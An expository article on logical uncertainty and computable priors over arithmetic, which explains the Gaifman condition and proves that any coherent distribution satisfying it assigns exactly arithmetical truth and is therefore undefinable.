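# Convergence to Mathematical Truth under Computable Logical Priors

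## Arithmetical sentences, coherent probabilities and computability

A logical prior assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal mathematical language before anyone has proved or refuted them. Philosophers and logicians have studied such assignments since the mid-twentieth century as part of inductive logic, the attempt to give exact rules for reasoning from evidence to uncertain conclusions. Researchers who work on the theory of idealised agents have since taken up the subject, because an agent with limited computing time will be unsure of mathematical facts as well as physical ones.

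Ideally, such a reasoner would learn from examples. For instance, a sentence might state that every natural number has a certain property, which a computer can check for any given number. If the sentence is true, the property will hold each time the reasoner checks 0, 1, 2 and so on, and its confidence in the sentence should presumably climb towards certainty. The Gaifman condition, named after the logician Haim Gaifman, states this requirement precisely, and no computable procedure can fully meet it. Even under a weaker version of the requirement, a computable reasoner that converges on believing every true sentence of this universal kind will disbelieve true sentences of a slightly more complicated kind. Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote up this theorem, which came from a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New report* (2014) made it public.

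### Uncertainty about settled questions

A mathematical sentence is either true or false, but someone who doesn't know which can still assign it a probability. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) starts with the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π. The digit is not random, but nobody has the resources to compute it, and anyone who had to bet on it would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one tenth.

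*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between logical and everyday uncertainty with a computer whose program is known. Someone may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see. They may also know the input but not have worked out the output, for example when the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Reasoning alone can resolve the second uncertainty, but resolving the first requires observing the coin toss.

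Mathematicians face this sort of uncertainty. Before trying any divisions, they can reasonably estimate the chance that a large number N is prime as 1/ln N. They also have degrees of belief about conjectures. Garrabrant and colleagues opened their paper with two that had a good deal of evidence but no proof, the Riemann hypothesis and the twin prime conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis has since been proved. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with the AI system Claude, and by the next day it had passed the checks of the organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean, as Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many primes p have p + 2 prime as well, is still open. In September 2026 the statistician Weijie Su, working with an OpenAI model, showed that infinitely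 many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. The record had stood at 246 for twelve years until that summer. Su told 韩 (2026), in the China Science Daily interview *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the conjecture was still a long way from a proof.

The ordinary laws of probability rule out uncertainty about theorems. They require that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because any statement implies a true one. Anyone who obeys the laws must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same argument applies to every theorem, however long its shortest proof. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. A logically omniscient reasoner whose axioms suffice for the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been certain of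 the hypothesis before the proof was found.

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem to I. J. Good in 1950 and credit Ian Hacking, in 1967, with an early proposal for relaxing the inequality until the reasoner has proved the implication. That proposal gives little guidance on which probabilities to hold in the meantime. Gaifman's *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements* (2004) discusses the problem as one of limited deductive capacity and sketches a rigorous way to assign probabilities to statements of pure arithmetic.

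### Peano arithmetic and its models

The sentences are written in the language of arithmetic. This language has symbols for zero, "the next number after", addition, multiplication and order, as well as the logical terms "and", "or", "not", "if", "for every number" and "there is a number". Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard system of axioms in this language. A few of its axioms fix how the basic operations behave. The rest express induction, the principle that a property holds of all numbers if it holds of 0 and if, whenever it holds of a number, it also holds of the next. PA has infinitely many axioms, because there is an induction axiom for every property that a formula can express, but a program can recognise which sentences are axioms.

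A program can also check proofs, so it can list all the theorems of PA, but no program can decide, for every sentence, whether that sentence is on the list.

The language of arithmetic can also express claims about proofs and computer programs. Following Kurt Gödel, one can give every sentence, proof and program a code number, which turns claims about them into claims about numbers. For example, "PA is consistent" becomes the arithmetical sentence "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA", abbreviated Con(PA).

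A model of PA is any structure in which the axioms of PA hold. The intended model, called the standard model, consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. An arithmetical sentence is true if it holds in the standard model, and true arithmetic is the set of all true arithmetical sentences.

PA also has models other than the natural numbers. Gödel proved that PA, if consistent, does not prove Con(PA), so adding the negation of Con(PA) to the axioms produces no contradiction. Any consistent set of axioms has a model, and in a model of these axioms some element satisfies the formula "x encodes a proof of 0 = 1". No ordinary number encodes such a proof, so this element must be an extra one that lies beyond all the ordinary numbers. Models with such extra elements are called nonstandard.

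### Four kinds of sentence

Logicians sort arithmetical sentences by the quantifiers at the front. In the table, R stands for a relation that a computation can always check in finite time.

| Class | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | there is an x such that R(x) | "This program halts." |
| Π1 (universal) | for every x, R(x) | "PA is consistent." |
| Σ2 | there is an x such that for every y, R(x, y) | "This program halts on only finitely many inputs." |
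| Π2 | for every x there is a y such that R(x, y) | "There are infinitely many twin primes." |

For the halting claim, R(x) is "the program stops within x steps". If the program halts, one can turn the record of its run into a proof in PA that it halts. The same works for every sentence of this form, so PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. PA does not refute every false one, because a program may run forever without PA proving that it does.

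Con(PA), by contrast, is a universal sentence, where R(x) is "x does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". A single counterexample would refute it, but checking finitely many values of x cannot prove it. If a universal sentence is false, its negation is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves the negation. Any universal sentence that PA does not refute is therefore true.

Finite evidence cannot, in general, prove or refute a sentence with two quantifiers. In the Σ2 example, let y encode an input and a number of steps. The program halts on only finitely many inputs exactly when there is a bound x such that, for every y, if the input in y is larger than x, then the program has not halted on it within the given number of steps. The twin prime conjecture is a Π2 sentence, which means that for every x there is a y larger than x such that y and y + 2 are both prime. Finding a new pair of twin primes settles this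 only for the values of x below the pair, and infinitely many remain. A long stretch with no pair does not refute the conjecture, since another pair may come later. The negation of a Π2 sentence is Σ2, and vice versa. For instance, the negation of the twin prime conjecture is that there is a number x beyond which no twin primes occur.

The classification continues with Σ3, Π3 and so on, adding one alternation of quantifiers at each level. Every arithmetical sentence is equivalent to a sentence at some level of the classification.

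### Coherent distributions

Let P give each arithmetical sentence a number between 0 and 1. P is coherent if it satisfies two conditions:

- if PA proves φ, then P(φ) = 1;
- if PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) uses this definition under the name "deductively closed". The familiar rules follow from it. PA proves "φ or not φ" and proves that the two are incompatible, so P(φ) + P(not φ) = 1. If PA proves "if φ then ψ", then φ is incompatible with "not ψ", so P(φ) + P(not ψ) = P(φ or not ψ) ≤ 1, which gives P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).

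The first condition requires logical omniscience. PA settles every claim about a particular digit of π, if only by a very long calculation, so a coherent distribution gives each such claim probability 0 or 1, not Yuan's one tenth. It can assign intermediate probabilities only to sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes, such as Con(PA).

A second description of the same objects is often easier to think with. A complete consistent extension of PA, or completion for short, is a consistent set of sentences that contains the axioms of PA and, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. If we list all the sentences as φ0, φ1, φ2 and so on, a completion is an infinite sequence of yes or no answers that never conflict with PA or with one another. True arithmetic is one of infinitely many completions, each of which is the set of all sentences that hold in some model of PA.

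Coherent distributions correspond exactly to probability measures on the set of completions. For a measure μ, P(φ) is the probability that a completion drawn from μ contains φ. P is coherent because every completion contains all the theorems of PA and none contains two incompatible sentences.

The other direction, from a coherent P to a measure, takes more work because coherence only guarantees that probabilities add up correctly over finitely many incompatible sentences, whereas a measure must be additive over countably many. Mercier and colleagues prove it with the compactness theorem of first-order logic, by which a set of sentences has a model if each of its finite subsets does. Suppose each sentence in a sequence implies the one before, and no completion of PA contains them all. By compactness, PA refutes some finite number of them taken together, so the sentences have probability 0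 from that point on. This is the continuity condition that a standard theorem of measure theory requires to extend P to a measure. Yuan tentatively attributes the correspondence to Gaifman.

For example, a coherent distribution can put weight 3/4 on one completion of PA that contains Con(PA) and weight 1/4 on another that contains its negation. It then gives every theorem of PA probability 1, Con(PA) probability 3/4, and every other sentence probability 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, depending on which of the two completions contain it. The completion with weight 1/4 is the theory of a nonstandard model. In general, when a true universal sentence has probability below 1, the shortfall is the weight on completions that contain its negation, and all of these describe nonstandard models. Yuan therefore reads a coherent distribution as uncertainty about which model of PA is the "true" natural numbers.

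On this picture, someone who accepts a new axiom, such as Con(PA), discards every completion that contains its negation and scales up the weights of those that remain. Proving a theorem of PA changes no probabilities, because the theorem already had probability 1. Yuan objects that real mathematicians do change their minds by thinking longer and proving more.

One answer to the objection is to require coherence only in the limit. Suppose a reasoner assigns a probability P_n(φ) to each sentence φ at each stage n of its computation, and that these values converge to a limit, the limiting probability of φ. The reasoner may be ignorant of most theorems at every stage and still have coherent limiting probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues, who credit Gaifman (1964) with the first formal version of this requirement, point out that it barely constrains any finite stage. A reasoner could assign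 probability 1 to both "the program outputs 0 on input 7" and "the program outputs 1 on input 7" until it finished the calculation, and its limiting probabilities could still be coherent. Logical inductors, the reasoners that Garrabrant and colleagues define, must meet stronger requirements. But only the limiting probabilities matter for questions about convergence to the truth, and there logical omniscience is a property of those limits.

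### Computable, approximable and definable probabilities

To address how hard a logical prior may be to calculate, Mercier and colleagues go back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He wanted an inductive logic to serve as the design for a "learning machine", with a language rich enough for all of empirical science. These two aims conflict to varying degrees.

A distribution P is computable if some program, given any sentence φ and any natural number n, halts and returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of P(φ).

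P is approximable (also called limit-computable or Δ2) if some program, given φ and n, always halts and returns an nth guess, and the guesses converge to P(φ) as n grows. There need not be a computable bound on how far the nth guess is from the limit. If a reasoner that runs on a computer has limiting probabilities, they are approximable, because its successive probabilities are the guesses.

P is arithmetically definable if some formula of arithmetic, with any number of quantifiers, defines the set of fractions within 2⁻ⁿ of P(φ), given φ and n. Every computable distribution is approximable, and every approximable one is arithmetically definable.

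The halting problem separates the first two grades. A program has value 1 if it halts and 0 if it does not. The nth guess at this value comes from running the program for n steps, and is 1 if the program has halted by then and 0 otherwise. If program A halts at its fourth step, the guesses for it are 0 until n = 4 and 1 from then on. If program B never halts, every guess for it is 0.

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
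|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess for A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guess for B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guess changes at most once for any program and always ends up right, so the value is approximable. But the two rows are identical at stage 3, and nothing at any later stage of B's row shows that the 0 is final. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide in every case whether a given program halts, so the value is not computable.

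Here a guess of 1 never has to be revised, but this is not true of approximable quantities in general. Suppose the value is 1 if program A halts and program B does not, and 0 otherwise. The natural guess starts at 0, rises to 1 if A halts, and falls back to 0 if B halts later, so either guess may have to be revised while B is still running. Guesses at a probability may rise and fall by noticeable amounts any finite number of times before they settle.

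Some quantities are definable but not approximable. One example is the quantity that equals 1 if a given program halts on only finitely many inputs and 0 if it halts on infinitely many. A formula with two quantifiers defines it. One way to guess its value is to run the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer, answering 0 whenever the program has just halted on a new input and 1 otherwise. The guesses settle on 1 if the program halts on only finitely many inputs, but they may alternate between 0 and 1 forever if it halts on infinitely many. Every other computable method also fails on some program.

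Mercier and colleagues dismiss approximable priors as a practical tool, writing that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". They reject the defence that statisticians also rely on results about the infinite long run, because large-sample theory provides guarantees on the rate of convergence and an approximable prior provides none. This seems right as an objection to using such priors. But approximability is also a good setting for impossibility theorems, since anything impossible for approximable distributions is also impossible for computable ones. The weaker condition is also hard to avoid, because no computable distribution is coherent, whereas some approximable ones are.

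### Two limits on definability

Much of what follows relies on two classical facts about arithmetic. The first is that the true Π2 sentences, which have two quantifiers, do not form a Σ2 set. That is, there is no checkable relation R such that a Π2 sentence φ is true exactly when there is an x such that, for every y, R(φ, x, y) holds. The corresponding fact one level down, that the true Π1 sentences do not form a Σ1 set, follows from Turing's result that no method decides whether a program halts. If the true Π1 sentences formed a Σ1 set, a program could list them all, including every true claim that some program runs forever. One could then decide whether a given program halts by running it while watching the list, because either the program would halt or the claim that it runs forever would appear. The gap between Σ2 and Π2 is analogous, with a limit of guesses in place of a finished computation.

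The other fact is Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetical truth has no arithmetical definition, which means that no formula T(x) in the language of arithmetic holds of the code number of a sentence exactly when that sentence is true. For any fixed level of the classification, as Mercier and colleagues note, there is a formula that defines truth for the sentences of that level, but these formulas need more quantifiers as the level rises, and no single formula works for the whole language.

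## The Gaifman condition

A universal sentence implies each of its instances. In any coherent distribution, then, "for every x, φ(x)" has at most the probability of "φ(0) and φ(1) and ... and φ(n)", however large n is. Each further instance either lowers this second probability or leaves it unchanged, so it approaches a limit as n grows, and the universal sentence cannot be more probable than that limit. Coherence allows it to be less probable. The Gaifman condition rules this out by requiring that, for every formula φ(x),

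P(for every x, φ(x)) = lim P(φ(0) and φ(1) and ... and φ(n)) as n → ∞.

Putting "not φ(x)" in place of φ(x) and subtracting both sides from 1 gives the existential form:

P(there is an x such that φ(x)) = lim P(φ(0) or φ(1) or ... or φ(n)) as n → ∞.

The existential form is perhaps easier to picture. Suppose someone who satisfies the condition is 30% confident that some natural number has a certain property. Then their probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it approaches 30% as n grows, so they cannot give probability 0 to every individual number having it.

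### From Carnap to higher-order logic

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap was the first to set up a programme of assigning probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. According to Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, his language had a list of names, finitely many predicates that apply to one object at a time, and no quantifiers. Such a language can describe the colour of raven number 17, but it has no sentence for "all ravens are black", so it needs no rule linking a universal sentence to its instances. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, moved to a full first-order language and supplied the rule. In 1966, Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended this work to a logic with infinitely long sentences and gave Gaifman's condition its name. Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, considers both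 contributions seminal and tries to extend them beyond any formalised language, including Scott and Krauss's.

Gaifman and Snir applied the condition to a language that contains arithmetic and some "empirical" predicates, such as "toss number x lands heads". A possible world is a way of interpreting the empirical predicates. All worlds share the ordinary natural numbers, so every purely arithmetical sentence has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. They proved that the probabilities of quantifier-free sentences then determine those of all other sentences.

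For example, take a fair coin and the sentence "for every x there is a y larger than x such that toss y lands heads", which says that heads comes up infinitely often. Applying the condition once to each quantifier gives

P(heads infinitely often) = lim (n → ∞) lim (m → ∞) P(each x ≤ n has a later toss, up to toss m, that lands heads).

The event on the right occurs exactly when at least one of the tosses n + 1, ..., m lands heads, which has probability 1 − 2^(n−m). For every n, this tends to 1 as m grows, so the sentence has probability 1. A sentence with more quantifier alternations needs more nested limits.

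*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) extends the condition to higher-order logic, where quantifiers can range over functions and properties as well as individual objects. The extended condition is that the probability that functions r and s are equal must be the greatest lower bound, over all finite lists of expressions for possible arguments, of the probability that r and s agree on the whole list. In this logic, "for every x, φ(x)" abbreviates an equation between φ and the function that is true of everything, so the universal form above is a special case. When the arguments are natural numbers, the lists need only contain the expressions 0, 1, 2 and so on.

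### Learning from instances

The condition owes its interest to what happens when a reasoner updates on instances. Let U be the universal sentence and let A_n be the conjunction of its first n instances. Since U implies A_n, the sentence "U and A_n" is equivalent to U, and the definition of conditional probability gives

P(U given A_n) = P(U and A_n) / P(A_n) = P(U) / P(A_n).

If P(U) is positive, the quotient tends to 1 exactly when P(A_n) tends to P(U), which is the Gaifman condition for this formula. If P(A_n) instead tends to a larger number L, the reasoner's confidence in U rises towards P(U)/L and never exceeds it. If P(U) is 0, the quotient is 0 whenever it is defined. Gaifman and Snir call a zero prior for a consistent sentence a form of dogmatism, "an a priori commitment that no evidence can alter".

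For a worked example, let B(x) mean "raven number x is black", where the axioms do not settle which ravens are black. A first reasoner gives probability 0.2 to the hypothesis that all ravens are black. The remaining 0.8 goes to the hypothesis that an independent toss of a fair coin settles the colour of each raven, in which case the first n ravens are all black with probability 1/2^n. Altogether,

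P(A_n) = 0.2 + 0.8/2^n.

This tends to 0.2, the prior probability of U, so the condition holds for B.

A second reasoner also gives U probability 0.2, but reserves 0.1 for another hypothesis: ravens 0, 1, 2 and so on are all black, and yet some raven is not black. The coin-tossing hypothesis gets the remaining 0.7, so

P(A_n) = 0.3 + 0.7/2^n.

The limit is now 0.3, and the posterior probability of U approaches 0.2/0.3, or 2/3.

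| Black ravens seen | P(U), first reasoner | P(U), second reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.308 |
| 5 | 0.889 | 0.621 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.665 |
| 20 | 0.999996 | 0.666665 |

After ten black ravens, the second reasoner gives probability 0.9989 to the next one being black, slightly more than the first reasoner's 0.9981. The second reasoner is also at least 99.7% sure that the next million ravens, or any other finite number, will all be black. But this reasoner cannot get from "any finite number" to "all" by observing more ravens, because the reserved hypothesis predicts every observation as well as U does.

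Meeting the condition does not guarantee learning either. Hutter and colleagues consider a reasoner who puts all the probability on the coin tosses. P(A_n) is then 1/2^n, which tends to 0, and U has probability 0, so the condition holds for B. But however many black ravens this reasoner has seen, it gives the next one an even chance of being black and remains certain that a non-black raven exists. They conclude that a prior has to give quantified sentences positive probability explicitly, even if it is used only to predict the next raven.

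### Omega-inconsistency

The second reasoner's 0.1 looks like probability spent on a contradiction. It belongs to theories that contain B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on, and also contain "there is an x such that not B(x)". Logicians call a theory omega-inconsistent if, for some formula, it proves every numerical instance and also proves that there is an exception. (Omega is the usual symbol for the sequence of natural numbers.)

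Such a theory can still be consistent. Any finite set of the instances, say those up to B(1000), is compatible with an exception, which might be number 1001. By compactness, the whole set of sentences has a model, in which the exception lies beyond every ordinary number.

In a simple example, Hutter and colleagues add to the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on a second chain of objects that has no first or last member. They let B hold of everything except one member of the second chain. The only expressions for numbers in the example are 0, "the successor of 0" and so on, so none refers to anything in that chain. If a distribution puts all its weight on this model, each instance of B has probability 1 and the universal sentence has probability 0.

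Arithmetic provides an example that needs no new predicate. Adding the negation of Con(PA) to PA gives a theory that is consistent but omega-inconsistent. The theory proves that some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, but for each standard natural number n, PA proves that n does not encode such a proof.

More first-order axioms would not help. The compactness argument applies to any first-order axioms that hold of the ordinary numbers and leave B undecided, because no set of first-order sentences can express "every number is one of 0, 1, 2, ...". A logic with infinitely long sentences can express this. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) treats probability in such a logic, and one of its results shows how the restriction works.

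The proof in *The Principles of Probability* applies induction to the infinitely long formula "x = 0 or x = 1 or x = 2 or ...". The formula holds of 0, and if it holds of a number, it holds of the next, so it holds of every number. Under this stronger system, all models, except for a set of probability 0, are copies of the ordinary numbers, and the system proves every true arithmetical sentence. However, no program can list its theorems, since no program can list the truths of arithmetic.

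### Countable additivity and named objects

The limit in the Gaifman condition resembles a rule that every coherent distribution already obeys. The measure μ on completions that corresponds to such a distribution is countably additive, so P(A_n) tends to the measure of the set of completions that contain all the instances. Some of these completions contain U, while others contain all the instances together with the negation of U. So for every coherent distribution,

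lim P(A_n) = P(U) + μ(completions with every instance and "not U").

For the second reasoner, this equation is 0.3 = 0.2 + 0.1. Countable additivity implies the equation but does not determine the last term. The Gaifman condition requires that term to be 0 for every formula.

Hutter and colleagues generalise this. They call a model separating if any two functions that are named in the language and differ in the model also differ at some named argument. For a universal sentence, this means that if there is an exception, some exception has a name. They prove that a distribution satisfies the condition exactly when the non-separating models have total weight 0. The language has only countably many formulas, so if each contributes a set of models with weight 0, the union of these sets also has weight 0.

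Much therefore depends on which names the language contains. Hutter and colleagues show this by adding an operator that turns descriptions into names. "The object that lacks B" then names the exception in the second chain, so that exception no longer makes the model non-separating. A distribution can satisfy the condition for the enlarged list of names and still fail to learn "everything has B" from B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on. They therefore left the operator out of their logic.

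Another approach is to admit only worlds in which every object has a name, as Gaifman and Snir did with the ordinary numbers. Mercier and colleagues find this a natural assumption for inductive logic. If the individuals form a sequence, "all swans are white" means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. They also state, as a proposition, that under this assumption the Gaifman condition holds for any P that gives probability 1 to whatever is true in all such worlds and adds the probabilities of incompatible sentences.

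The proposition is false as stated. A counterexample uses a language with names c0, c1, c2 and so on, and a single predicate B. In world n, every object except cn has B. Each sentence contains only finitely many names. If it contains neither cm nor cn, it has the same truth value in worlds m and n, because swapping those two objects turns one world into the other. Its truth value is therefore the same in all worlds from some n on. Let P give each sentence this eventual truth value. P meets both requirements of the proposition. But "some object lacks B" has probability 1, since it is true in every world, while "c0 lacks B or ... or cn lacks B" has probability 0 for every n.

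This P is not countably additive over the worlds with named objects. Compactness guarantees countable additivity when all models are admitted, but compactness fails for this smaller class. No world in the class satisfies all of the sentences "some object lacks B", "c0 has B", "c1 has B" and so on, although any finite number of them can hold together. Mercier and colleagues take the countably additive measure in their proof from a result of Gaifman and Snir, whose definition of a probability already includes the Gaifman condition. The implication holds if countable additivity over the named worlds is added as an assumption, and Hutter and colleagues prove both the implication and its converse under that assumption for separating models.

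### A prior that satisfies the condition

To learn every universal sentence that could be true, a prior must give each one positive probability as well as satisfy the Gaifman condition. Hutter and colleagues call a distribution Cournot if it gives positive probability to every sentence that has a separating model. The name comes from Antoine Augustin Cournot's principle that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. Hutter and colleagues prove that a distribution can confirm every universal sentence with a separating model exactly when it is Cournot and satisfies the Gaifman condition. The Cournot property must cover sentences of every form because any sentence ψ is equivalent to the universal sentence "for every x, ψ and x = x".

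Their construction of such a prior is short:

1. List all the sentences that have a separating model as χ1, χ2, χ3 and so on.
2. For each i, choose a separating model in which χi holds and give it weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1.
3. Let the probability of a sentence be the total weight of the chosen models in which it holds.

The probability of each χi is at least the weight of its model, so the distribution is Cournot. All the weight is on separating models, so the Gaifman condition holds. The construction is not an algorithm, because no program can decide which sentences have a separating model. Hutter and colleagues describe an agent that reasons with this prior and call it fictitious for that reason.

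Hutter and colleagues show that the Gaifman condition can conflict with what they call the strong Cournot property, which requires positive probability for every consistent sentence, whether or not it has a separating model. In a language whose only name is a, the sentence "a has p, and some x lacks p" is consistent, but its only instance is "a has p, and a lacks p", so the existential form of the condition forces its probability to be 0. The same conflict arises in arithmetic. The negation of Con(PA) is consistent with PA, but PA refutes each of its instances, so the condition again forces probability 0. A distribution that gives every sentence undecided by PA a probability strictly between 0 and 1 therefore violates the condition.

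### A prior that samples sentences

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) instead builds a prior from sentences, without choosing models. A random process generates sentences of first-order logic one at a time, using a simple grammar that makes shorter sentences more likely. The process accepts each sentence unless it contradicts those already accepted, and continues forever. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears in the resulting theory.

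A provable sentence is consistent with every consistent theory, so it eventually enters the theory with probability 1. If the theory contains "φ or ψ", it cannot also contain the negations of both, so at least one of φ and ψ eventually appears. Demski uses arguments like these to show that the prior obeys the laws of probability for logically omniscient reasoners. Every consistent sentence also has positive probability, since the sampler may draw it first.

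No program can run this process exactly, because none can decide whether a set of sentences is consistent, but a program can approximate the prior. To estimate the probability of φ, it draws sentences until it reaches φ or its negation. After each draw, it searches for contradictions for a fixed time and withdraws the latest sentence if it finds one. After each run, it starts again with a longer search time. Undetected contradictions become rarer as the search time grows, and the proportion of runs that end in φ converges to the probability of φ under the prior.

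The prior fails the Gaifman condition for the same reason that it is so open-minded. Take a language with symbols for zero and successor, and let θ be the sentence "0 has B; if a number has B, so does the next; and some x lacks B". θ contradicts induction, but the sampler starts from pure logic, without the axioms of PA. There θ is consistent: it holds of the ordinary numbers together with one extra object that is its own successor and lacks B. The sampler therefore draws θ first with some positive probability ε. θ implies B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on, and it contradicts U, so

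P(A_n) ≥ P(U) + ε for every n.

As Demski notes, seeing instances raises the probability of U. But however many the reasoner sees, that probability never exceeds P(U)/(P(U) + ε), which is less than 1.

Starting the sampler from the axioms of PA removes θ but not the problem. The sampler can draw the negation of Con(PA) first, so Con(PA) has probability below 1. Every instance of Con(PA) already has probability 1, so conditioning on the instances changes nothing. In general, a coherent distribution already assigns probability 1 or 0 to every arithmetic sentence that a finite check can settle. Conditioning on the true instances of a universal sentence therefore can't raise its probability, and the Gaifman condition requires the distribution to give every true universal sentence probability 1.

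Participants at a MIRI workshop in December 2013 discussed other requirements for a good prior. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, lists one that a sentence of length ℓ should have probability at least 2^(−ℓ) unless coherence forces that probability to be 0. This requirement is a precise form of open-mindedness, and by the argument about Con(PA) it is incompatible with the Gaifman condition for any prior that assigns probability 1 to the axioms of PA.

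The workshop also found that Demski's prior works poorly for reasoning from the general to the particular. Suppose the axioms leave φ(1), φ(2) and so on open, and the reasoner learns that exactly 90% of the first 10^100 of these sentences are true. The prior still gives those with short descriptions a probability of about 0.5, rather than the expected 0.9 or so. This is because the sampler tends to draw the shortest sentences first, when the 90% total hardly constrains it, and accepts each sentence or its negation with equal chance. Hahn credits Paul Christiano with first raising the problem.

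Demski acknowledged in 2012 that the probability of a generalisation does not go to 1, which he said fits the semantics of first-order logic but is undesirable in some applications. Arithmetic is surely one of these, because it is about the ordinary natural numbers, and any probability reserved for an exception beyond all of them is assigned to a falsehood. A sampler that rejects only contradictions cannot remove this probability, since a consistent but omega-inconsistent theory never produces a contradiction.

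## Why the full Gaifman condition amounts to arithmetical truth

A coherent distribution that meets the Gaifman condition gives every true universal sentence probability 1, because PA proves each of its instances. The condition then applies to sentences built from universal ones, and so on at every further level. As a result, only one coherent distribution on the sentences of arithmetic meets the condition, and it gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false sentence probability 0.

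Demski gave a short proof of this result in *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, a mailing-list thread that Laurent (2013) opened about the work of Hutter and his co-authors. Mercier and colleagues prove it as a theorem about coherent distributions over PA.

### One quantifier at a time

Let P be coherent and satisfy the Gaifman condition. Every arithmetical sentence is provably equivalent to one with all its quantifiers at the front, followed by a checkable relation R. Because P is coherent, it gives provably equivalent sentences the same probability, so it is enough to consider sentences of this form. The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers.

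A sentence with no quantifiers is a claim about particular numbers, such as "17 is prime". PA proves it if it is true and refutes it if it is false, so P gives it the right value.

Now suppose that P is right about every sentence with k quantifiers, and take a sentence "for every x, φ(x)" with k + 1.

- If it is true, then φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all true, and each has k quantifiers and therefore probability 1. Any finite number of them also have probability 1 together, since the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, which is 0. The limit of these probabilities is 1, and the Gaifman condition gives the universal sentence the same value.
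- If it is false, then some instance φ(n) is false and has probability 0. The universal sentence implies φ(n), so by coherence its probability is also 0.

That leaves sentences of the form "there is an x such that φ(x)". Each is the negation of the universal sentence "for every x, not φ(x)", which also has k + 1 quantifiers. P gives the universal sentence the correct probability, and the two probabilities add up to 1, so P gives the existential sentence the correct probability too. This completes the induction.

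Coherence does the work wherever a single instance decides the matter, and the Gaifman condition does it wherever all the instances are needed:

| Sentence | If true, probability 1 by | If false, probability 0 by |
|---|---|---|
| R(n) | proof in PA | refutation in PA |
| Π1: for every x, R(x) | Gaifman condition | coherence |
| Σ1: there is an x such that R(x) | coherence | Gaifman condition |
| Π2: for every x there is a y such that R(x, y) | Gaifman condition | coherence |
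| Σ2: there is an x such that for every y, R(x, y) | coherence | Gaifman condition |

The twin prime conjecture is an example. If it is true, then for each n, PA proves that a pair of twin primes lies beyond n, by exhibiting one. All these instances have probability 1, so the conjecture does too. If it is false, the last pair lies below some number m, and "No twin primes lie beyond m" is a true universal sentence. That sentence has probability 1, so the conjecture has probability 0. In both cases, P assigns the conjecture the correct probability before any primes have been checked.

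Mercier and colleagues make a similar argument, with two small slips that don't affect the result. They attribute the whole Σ1 row to the fact that PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, but this explains only the true ones. "Some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1" is false, but PA does not refute it, so the Gaifman condition is needed to bring its probability down to 0. They also multiply the probabilities of incompatible sentences in their statement of the theorem, when they should add them.

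The proof needs only the few PA axioms that fix how the basic operations behave, since these settle every checkable instance. It does not use the induction axioms. Starting from a weaker theory would therefore not avoid the collapse, unless the theory were too weak to settle simple calculations.

Among the completions of PA, P puts all its weight on true arithmetic. Every other completion contains the negation of some universal sentence along with all of that sentence's instances, and the Gaifman condition gives such completions no weight. P therefore assigns probability 0 or 1 to every arithmetical sentence, so conditioning on further arithmetical sentences never changes it.

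### No formula defines this distribution

Since P(φ) = 1 exactly when φ is true, a formula that defined P would also define arithmetical truth, so by Tarski's theorem no such formula exists. This can also be shown directly. If some formula defined P, Gödel's method of self-reference would produce a sentence λ that PA proves equivalent to "P(λ) is less than 1/2". If λ is true, then P(λ) = 1, which is not less than 1/2, so λ is false. If λ is false, then P(λ) = 0, so λ is true.

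Therefore, no coherent distribution that meets the full condition is arithmetically definable, however many quantifiers the definition uses. Approximable distributions are definable with only a few quantifiers, so no coherent one meets the condition. Demski concluded in Laurent's thread that the condition seems useless for distributions meant to capture uncertainty about mathematics.

The theorem also bears on Putnam's two demands, a language rich enough for all of empirical science and probabilities accessible enough for a learning machine. Mercier and colleagues take the first to require at least the language of arithmetic, and the second to require probabilities as low as possible in the hierarchy of definitions, ideally computable ones. They say Gaifman credited Putnam with discovering the trade-off between the two and thought philosophers of probability had neglected it. Under the Gaifman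 condition, meeting the first demand rules out even the weakest form of the second. Arithmetic is a modest reading of the first demand, because physics needs real and complex analysis.

### Definability for empirical sentences only

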